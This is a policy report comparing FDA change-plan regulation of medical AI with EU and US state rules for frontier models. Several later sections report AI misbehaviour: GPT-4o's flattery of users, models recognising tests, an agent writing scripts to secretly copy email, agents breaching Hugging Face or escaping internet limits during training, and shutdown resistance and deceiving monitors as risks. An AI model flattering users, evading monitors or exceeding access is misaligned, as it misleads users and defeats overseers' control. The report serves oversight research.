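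The FDA is already trying something close to this exchange of weaker evidence for closer monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, a pilot called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. The pilot could provide useful evidence on whether companies report problems promptly if the FDA publishes the failures as well as the successes.

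### Responses to the consultation

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales of risk but wanted clear criteria and worked examples. It argued that without these, companies might describe similar devices differently, and a small difference in wording could lead to much heavier requirements. It also opposed treating devices for patients as riskier by default. A tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is indeed less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medication, though patients are generally less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer.

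Companies differ on how urgently they need new rules. UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper and called on the FDA to lead, while the head of Aidoc, which makes imaging software, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. MedTech Dive found that device companies responding to the FDA's earlier consultation on monitoring preferred existing rules to new requirements. Companies that want lighter premarket review may therefore resist the monitoring duties that would justify it.

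Medical groups in that earlier consultation wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, and patients wanted stronger reporting. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients while supporting innovation. That position could fit either side of the exchange.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring and told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but says they do not always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The proposed exchange would do little to address his concern because it applies only to products the FDA regulates as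 devices.

So some supporters of stronger monitoring may not have agreed to weaker evidence at approval. The FDA could adopt stronger monitoring without accepting weaker evidence, at least for devices whose mistakes are serious.

The agency does not appear to have published draft guidance since the consultation closed. Its officials discussed frameworks for generative AI with their British counterparts at a conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The agency issued its final guidance on change plans more than five years after the first discussion paper, although it began authorising such plans in 2020.

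ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December. Faster review of each change could reduce the need to accept weak evidence at the start, but the FDA would need enough reviewers to keep up.

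## What must developers of frontier models show before release and after it?

A company that builds a medical chatbot on a frontier model relies on a product the FDA has not assessed. The model's developer is subject to other, recent rules. The European Union's have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. All four sets of rules require the largest developers to assess a model's most serious risks and disclose what they find. None requires a regulator's approval before release.

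### Which models and developers the rules cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice drafted by independent experts, particularly the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing, but improves safety only if companies adopt it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with Article 55. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

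California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws and the template for the other two. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word.

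The states' threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. They address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

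Most of the state duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of a frontier model has to report incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but does not have to publish an assessment of the model's dangers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a very capable model without publishing anything about its catastrophic risks.

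### What must exist by the day of release

In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects model parameters from theft and responds to incidents. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

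California lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and does not set a level of risk at which they must hold a model back. Under an FDA change plan, by contrast, a reviewer reads the acceptance criteria before the maker can rely on them. California also lets developers publish the transparency report at the same time as the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release.

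New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act has no such prohibition and follows California's approach. Public.Law's copy of the statute, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for the transparency duties when checked on 24 October.

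New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This condition resembles a licence, but the filing does not depend on whether the model is safe. The act lists only the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts as required contents, though the state's new AI office can ask for more information.

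Illinois requires a similar filing from January 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file. It doesn't require a framework until a year later, so during 2027 a large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. The developer should already have one for California.

Under the EU Code, developers also report to a regulator. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer submits before release and which covers the model's behaviour, its risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can therefore see the developer's reasoning in much more detail than the public can in California. The developer still decides whether to release the model. Under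 Measure 4.2, as Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) summarises it, that decision depends on whether the developer considers the systemic risks acceptable.

### What outsiders examine

The Code is the only one of the four that calls for outsiders to test the model itself. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and versions with the fewest safeguards.

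That access matters because a refusal may come from a filter around the model, and an evaluator who sees only the finished product might wrongly conclude that the model cannot help with a weapon. The exceptions are harder to judge because qualified evaluators are few, so a developer in a hurry might truthfully report that none was available.

California and New York require developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but do not require them to involve any. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

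Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the other two states have no equivalent requirement. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor's fee but cannot make it depend on the result. The developer must provide unredacted documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

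The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. The audit would expose a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but a developer that promised very little could pass easily. The audit is also annual, so a faulty assessment might not be discovered until months after release.

Two New York bills, neither of which has become law, address these weaknesses. The first, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July, would require outside verifiers to check each year whether a developer had followed its framework and whether its redactions and public statements were justified. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the state could do this work. The second, from Senator Gounardes and published by the New York State Senate, would have the state's AI office set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028. This bill would make more difference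 because it would limit the developer's freedom to choose an easy test.

### When a changed model needs a new report

All three states require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. None of the acts defines the phrase, but each requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

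This approach has some merit, because legislators could hardly have listed every change that might make a model dangerous. But a developer can choose criteria that rarely require a report. Suppose its framework calls an update substantial if the model's score on a test of hacking skill has risen by more than ten points, and the developer releases monthly updates that each add four points. If the framework compares each version with the one before it, no update ever counts as substantial, even though the score rises by 48 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one the developer reported on, the third update requires a report.

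This resembles bio-creep in a device, except that the risk is a dangerous capability growing rather than accuracy declining. The choice of reference point matters just as much here, and the state laws leave it to the developer.

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. This could be a serious incident or new research showing that the original tests were unreliable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before users get the change. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not materially changed. In the hacking example, the AI Office would therefore learn of the rising scores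 within about six months, even if no single update seemed important.

The Code needs such a trigger because the EU does not treat each update as a new model. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that everything a provider builds on the same large initial training run is one model, whether the work happens before or after release. A version given much more training in programming would therefore legally be the same model, with the same continuing duties.

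### When somebody else modifies the model

The same guidelines contain a separate test for a company that modifies another developer's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company does not know the original figure, and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

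California and New York count differently. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A company that lightly adapts another developer's model therefore seems to have no duties, even if the original model is far above the threshold.

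The two approaches can give opposite answers, as these invented figures show. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁶ operations and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁶, the addition is less than a third of the original amount, so the EU would not treat the company as the provider. California would probably treat it as a frontier developer, because it has used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations and the second company adds 3 × 10²⁵, the company becomes the provider in the EU, but even the combined total is too small for the state laws to apply.

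Computing power is easy to measure, and thresholds based on it spare thousands of small companies from duties meant for a few large ones. But it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Someone with access to a model's parameters can remove many of its refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Neither the EU's test nor the states' would make that person responsible for a new assessment, although the original developer should have considered the possibility of such a modification before publishing the parameters.

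### Learning in service, stored memory and new tools

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that handles office work. Later, the developer lets the underlying model learn from each day's tasks, gives the agent stored notes on past tasks, and connects it to a company's payment system. Each change could alter the agent's behavior, but the laws do not treat them alike.

**Learning in service** changes the model's parameters, so the result can count as a modified version under all three state laws. The developer would still need to test the model to decide whether a particular night's learning was substantial, but the laws do not require such tests at any fixed interval. If the change built up slowly, the developer might have no reason to test.

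Under the Code, switching on the learning would be a deliberate change, and the developer would have to assess it first if it could materially undermine the earlier safety argument. It is less clear how the Code applies to what the model learns afterwards, since nobody chose those changes individually. A sensible reading is that the developer has to assess the learning process before starting it, then update the report when testing or use reveals a material effect. The six-month rule is a backstop for the most capable models.

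Stored memory does not change the model's parameters, so a developer in California could argue that it has not modified the model. The statute partly supports the opposite view, because it defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs, which could include a store of notes. But a frontier model must also be a foundation model trained on broad data, and that description fits the parameters better than the notes. In practice, the developer's own framework would probably determine the answer.

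New tools raise the same difficulty in the states. In the EU, Measure 7.6 lists access to additional tools, further training and more computing power for each answer as examples of changes that may require an updated report. It also mentions material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Memory is not among these examples, but it would probably count if it materially changed what the model could do.

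The Code as written is broader than the state laws, but it binds the model's developer, and the customer may add the memory or the payment system. The developer might not know that the customer has done so. The customer has no duty under the Code and is not a frontier developer under the state laws. It may have duties under the AI Act's separate rules if it uses the agent for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring.

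### What developers must report after release

The state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

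Only the fourth kind is reportable even if nobody is harmed. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, because otherwise developers that tested their models more thoroughly would have more to report. Theft of a model's parameters is not a reportable incident in any of the three states unless someone is hurt.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

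The reporting periods also start at different points. Suppose an engineer finds logs on 1 June that make it reasonable to believe a model has deceived its monitors, and the company finishes investigating on 20 June. Illinois counts from the reasonable belief, so the report is due on 4 June. New York counts from either the reasonable belief or a determination that an incident has occurred. A company might therefore argue for 23 June, though belief seems to have been included so that the earlier date, 4 June, would apply. California counts from discovery, so the report is due on 16 June if finding the logs counts as discovery, or on 5 July if discovery means the end of the investigation.

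EU law covers more incidents. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's parameters), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

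If a chatbot played a role in one patient's death, the model's developer could therefore have to report it within ten days in the EU. The three states would usually require no report unless the developer had lost control of the model. The state laws are aimed at mass casualties, and ordinary product and device law may cover a single death, but regulators will get fewer early warnings if fewer incidents have to be reported.

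Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so reporting depends on monitoring. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* emphasises that signatories must keep track of relevant information throughout the model's life, and the Code also requires monitoring after release. The state laws are weaker. They require a large developer's framework to cover how it identifies and responds to incidents, but they let the developer decide how closely to monitor its models.

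A frontier model may cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it, a danger that device law rarely has to consider. The states address this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers in California may set another reasonable schedule themselves, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

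Most of this information will stay confidential. The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, whereas the FDA's database of device incidents is open to anyone. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois' in 2029. A hospital that wants to know whether its supplier's model has been involved in an incident will have to ask the supplier.

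### The four sets of rules compared

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| **What must a large developer have before release?** | Risk assessment, safety framework and Model Report for the AI Office | Published framework and transparency report | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement | As in New York, with the framework from 2028 |
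| **Does an outsider approve the model?** | No, though outside evaluators usually test it | No | No | No, though an auditor checks compliance each year |
| **Which change requires a new report?** | One that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks; otherwise usually every six months for the most capable models | A "substantially modified version", by the developer's own test | As in California | As in California |
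| **What must it monitor and report afterwards?** | Systemic risks and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents and risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
| **How fast must it report incidents?** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

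The EU column combines law with a voluntary code. Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but the Model Report, the six-month updates and the exact deadlines bind only companies that have chosen to comply through the Code.

A future federal law could replace part of the state rules. All three states can let a developer meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

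### Voluntary commitments

Many developers had safety policies before these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe which capabilities the companies consider dangerous and which safeguards they will use. Companies can change these policies quickly. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

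The state laws give such policies some legal force. If a large developer adopts its policy as its frontier AI framework and then breaks it, New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The maximum EU fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may also lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

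Two promises from September 2026 have less legal force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable. Embedded evaluators could still be valuable, because they might see a model while its developer is changing it, which an annual auditor would not. If a developer published the promise to embed evaluators in its framework, the promise would become enforceable in the states, at least until the developer revised the framework.

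### Whether any government must approve a release

Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. After release, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can seek penalties when developers fail to file reports, make false statements or don't follow their own frameworks, but the acts do not give them the power to take a dangerous model off the market. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would face no fine under these provisions.

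China comes closest to requiring approval. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials test models before adding them to a public register, so in practice the filing works much like a licence. This duty applies only to services offered to the public in China, regardless of the model's capability. The tests focus largely on prohibited content, so they provide limited evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

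## Would an FDA-style change plan work for a frontier model that keeps learning?

Under an FDA-style change plan, a regulator would decide whether a developer may release a frontier model and which later changes the developer may make without seeking approval again. American and European regulators currently decide neither. Approval before release has well-known supporters. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had called for such a process.

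The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, concluded that foundation models are at least as complex and novel as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, and that their risks may be just as severe. It recommended approval before release and said developers should document the modifications they planned or could foresee. In 2024, however, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, and many companies share responsibility for a finished system. They thought better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

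Few frontier models learn continually yet. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes today's language models as largely static because of catastrophic forgetting. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, calls self-improvement an aspiration. But developers already retrain their models often, and many agents keep notes from one task to the next.

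The argument for a change plan has five premises:

1. The developer can list the permitted changes in advance.
2. An agreed measure shows whether a change is acceptable.
3. The model behaves in tests as it will in use.
4. Somebody will notice any harm after release in time, and the developer can undo it.
5. The model poses no risk to outsiders before release.

If all five are true, a regulator can approve the model once and leave later changes to the plan. They are roughly true of the intensive care alarm that the FDA uses as an example, but each is doubtful for a frontier model.

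### Listing the changes in advance

The maker of an alarm can promise that retraining will reduce false alarms, and a reviewer can check the few other things the alarm does. A frontier model has so many uses that an update for one may affect the rest. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured how often this happens. Before training each update, they declared which questions it should affect, such as medical ones. They then compared the old and new versions, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 fields.

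When an update targeted one subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions it changed were within the declared scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers on other subjects, and 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would have raised no concern, because accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points.

Usama and Qadir also found a remedy, which was to train the new version to repeat the old version's decisions on a sample of other questions. The updates could then pass a test showing that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared scope had changed. The test took between a few hundred and a few thousand questions and did not require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could run it on real requests. On one of the two main models, the remedy reduced a small gain in medicine.

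The change plan did not work for open-ended conversation, which is much of what people use frontier models for. Even with the model unchanged, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, and no update passed the test. Permitted changes also add up, so twelve monthly updates that each altered 5% of the decisions outside their scope could alter up to 60% in a year. As with bio-creep, the developer would need to compare each new version with both the previous version and a fixed earlier one.

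A plan could instead list the parts of the system that may change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit system that keeps its model fixed and lets an agent revise only the software around it, using a fixed set of edits and a fixed rule for accepting them. Before anyone uses the system, the developer can describe every version it could reach. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, confined a model's learning to a table of stored memory. Over seven tasks, the model's internal response to general mathematics questions changed by 26%, compared with 97% when it learned all the tasks through one shared add-on. However, the model learned new tasks less well with the table.

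However, restricting where a model can learn doesn't fully restrict what it does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories made agents use their tools worse in every model tested, even though no parameters changed. A developer can therefore list the kinds of change it will make but can't yet predict their effects with much confidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

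On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both accounts are the company's own, though unusually frank.

The update combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery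 in check. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Automated tests before release gave generally good results. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the good results against its testers' unease and released the update.

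OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April without announcing it in advance, because it expected the difference to be subtle. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one person pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and received praise for hunger. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, said several journalists had contacted him about the problem.

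By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's premarket checks failed because they did not cover flattery, and a change plan could easily have had the same gap. The FDA asks makers to consider the combined effect of their changes, but OpenAI did test the combined update and still missed it. Releasing a product to a few users first protects the others only if somebody looks for the right problem. In its small trial, OpenAI looked mainly at whether people liked the model, so it missed the flattery there too.

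Oversight after release worked much better, but the conditions were favourable. Many people noticed the fault in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model. If the company had relied only on ratings, it might have mistaken the flattery for an improvement. A fault that users enjoyed or could not see might have lasted for months.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. A regulator could require the same, but a rule that depends on such impressions would be hard to enforce.

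### Measuring a change in values

GPT-4o had become less inclined to give honest advice, though no less able to. Capability drift is a change in what a model can do, while drift in values or dispositions is a change in what it tends to do, including what it aims for, how it treats people and whether it accepts correction.

A regulator can set a non-inferiority margin for diagnostic accuracy because everyone agrees that missing more tumours is worse. People often disagree about values. Suppose an update makes a model five percentage points more likely to challenge what users tell it. Doctors may welcome this when a patient plans to stop taking tablets, but many people will object when the subject is politics. Somebody has to make the partly moral and political decision about which changes count as deterioration.

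Researchers have begun to measure such changes. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored information about a user shifted how models reasoned about questions with no verifiable answer. The effects were medium to large (roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations). The method sorts the model's stated reasoning into a fixed list of values, which the paper acknowledges may miss finer distinctions. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. The paper measures how far the notes have moved from a reference record, which can reveal a change but not whether it is for the worse.

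Developers' own limits don't provide an accepted margin either. *Silent Revision* (2026) quotes one framework that required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a particular test. Another at first ruled out releasing a high-risk model, but a later version allowed release with safeguards. That developer disclosed the change, but a limit is a weak constraint if the developer can rewrite it when a model fails to meet it.

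Some dispositions matter mainly in rare situations. To be 95% confident that a model resists shutdown in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks without seeing it resist once. Training can also produce a new disposition by accident. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company thought the cause might be training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

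A regulator could choose a few acts that nearly everyone considers wrong, such as deceiving the developer or disabling monitoring, and limit how often each may occur in tests. It would not need to measure the model's values as a whole, just as the FDA does not measure everything about a patient's health. Such limits seem the best place to start, but a model could stay within all of them and still drift in a direction nobody had thought to test, as GPT-4o did.

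### Tests that a model can recognise

A program that reads X-rays behaves the same whether an image comes from a patient or a tester, but a frontier model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and models have become much more capable since then.

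If a model behaves better in situations that look like tests, its test results will overstate its safety. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training may have rewarded caution in those situations. A model that keeps learning might also learn to recognize a regulator's tests, so the regulator would need a steady supply of new ones.

One remedy is to run the new version silently on real requests, so that the test looks like ordinary use. This works well for single questions but less well for agents, whose actions affect what happens next. For instance, if testers replay an email agent's day and the new version sends a message the original did not, they have to make up the reply, and the new version might notice that the reply is simulated.

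More realistic tests can be more dangerous. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent with no access to the outside world can do little harm in a test, but the test may reveal less about what the agent would do with that access.

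### Noticing harm and undoing it

The flattery in GPT-4o took about two days to identify after the release was complete. Other failures are harder to detect, even for a developer monitoring its own systems. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until 19 July, Hindustan Times reports. Customers may have even less chance of noticing a change, since *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that frontier models can change unannounced under the same name.

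A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Anthropic cut off access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of US export restrictions and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But withdrawing a model does not reverse what it has already done. Restoring the old parameters would also leave an agent's stored notes in place, which might lead the old version to repeat the new one's mistakes. If a model has learned separately from each customer, the developer needs a saved version of what it learned from each.

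Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies, and no change plan binds the people who use them. Goemans and colleagues write that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it uses more computing power for each answer, so a published model may become more dangerous without any retraining. Premarket review of such models has to cover what others might do with the parameters, because the regulator will have little control afterwards.

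### Risk before release

The Hugging Face breach began in an internal OpenAI test of advanced cyberattack skills and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. A model can therefore pose risks to outsiders before its release, and a change plan that took effect at release would come too late to reduce them.

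Even a bill written in response to such an incident can leave this gap. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. The bill covers systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing, so the breach itself might not have qualified.

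The FDA analogy can still hold despite this objection, because the agency's control begins before a product goes on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that developers of drugs and devices must pass approval gates before testing products on people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes similar controls on training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and might eventually need permission, as is required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

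A model that does not exist yet is difficult to assess. Its developer may not know what it will be able to do, and some of its abilities may come from tools added after training. A regulator could more easily examine the conditions under which the model will run, such as what it can access, who monitors it, and how quickly they can stop it. This does not require an accurate forecast of the model's abilities, although a very capable model might defeat precautions that worked for earlier ones.

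### Better training or better monitoring?

Developers instil values in a model mainly by training it before release. If those values never changed, they could put most of their effort into getting them right at the start. But Goemans and colleagues warn that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe, either because malicious users feed it harmful data or because the model accidentally loses its safety training.

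The worked example from earlier in the report gives a rough way to compare training with monitoring. Suppose a well-behaved model has a 2% chance each month of turning harmful, and that if it does, it causes 5 units of damage a month for the four months it takes to detect the problem. Each month of use then has an expected loss of 0.4. Training that halved the chance of turning harmful would reduce the loss to 0.2, and so would monitoring that halved the detection time. If the failure also caused an irreversible loss of 100, the expected loss would be 2.4. The same improvement in training would reduce that to 1.2, but the same improvement in monitoring would reduce it only to 2.2.

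By this reasoning, developers should work hardest before release on dispositions that could lead to permanent harm, such as a willingness to help with a biological attack. For faults like flattery, which a developer can correct in a day, it may be more efficient to rely more on monitoring. However, a developer can only make this comparison if it knows how much its training has reduced the risk, and nobody can yet measure this reliably. A developer that relied on training alone would have little evidence about whether it had worked, so it needs some monitoring even for the dispositions that matter most.

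Developers could also try to instil values that later learning will not change. This would be valuable if the values were right, but would make the model harder to correct if they were wrong. A disposition to accept correction is useful in both cases, because it gives developers a chance to fix training mistakes that later checks reveal. It would also be one of the most important dispositions to keep testing.

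### For and against licensing

Supporters of approval disagree about what a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants approval for foundation models, because their faults can spread to every product built on them, and separate approval for some high-risk applications. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods suit applications better, since a reviewer can assess whether a product works for a particular purpose. It says that probably no one could identify all the possible harms of a general model in advance, and suggests borrowing from how financial regulators treat risks to the whole financial system.

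AI Now also considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful form of regulation. A company that needs approval to sell its product has a strong reason to produce evidence, and the FDA has less power to act once a product is on the market. This is a good argument against relying entirely on monitoring.

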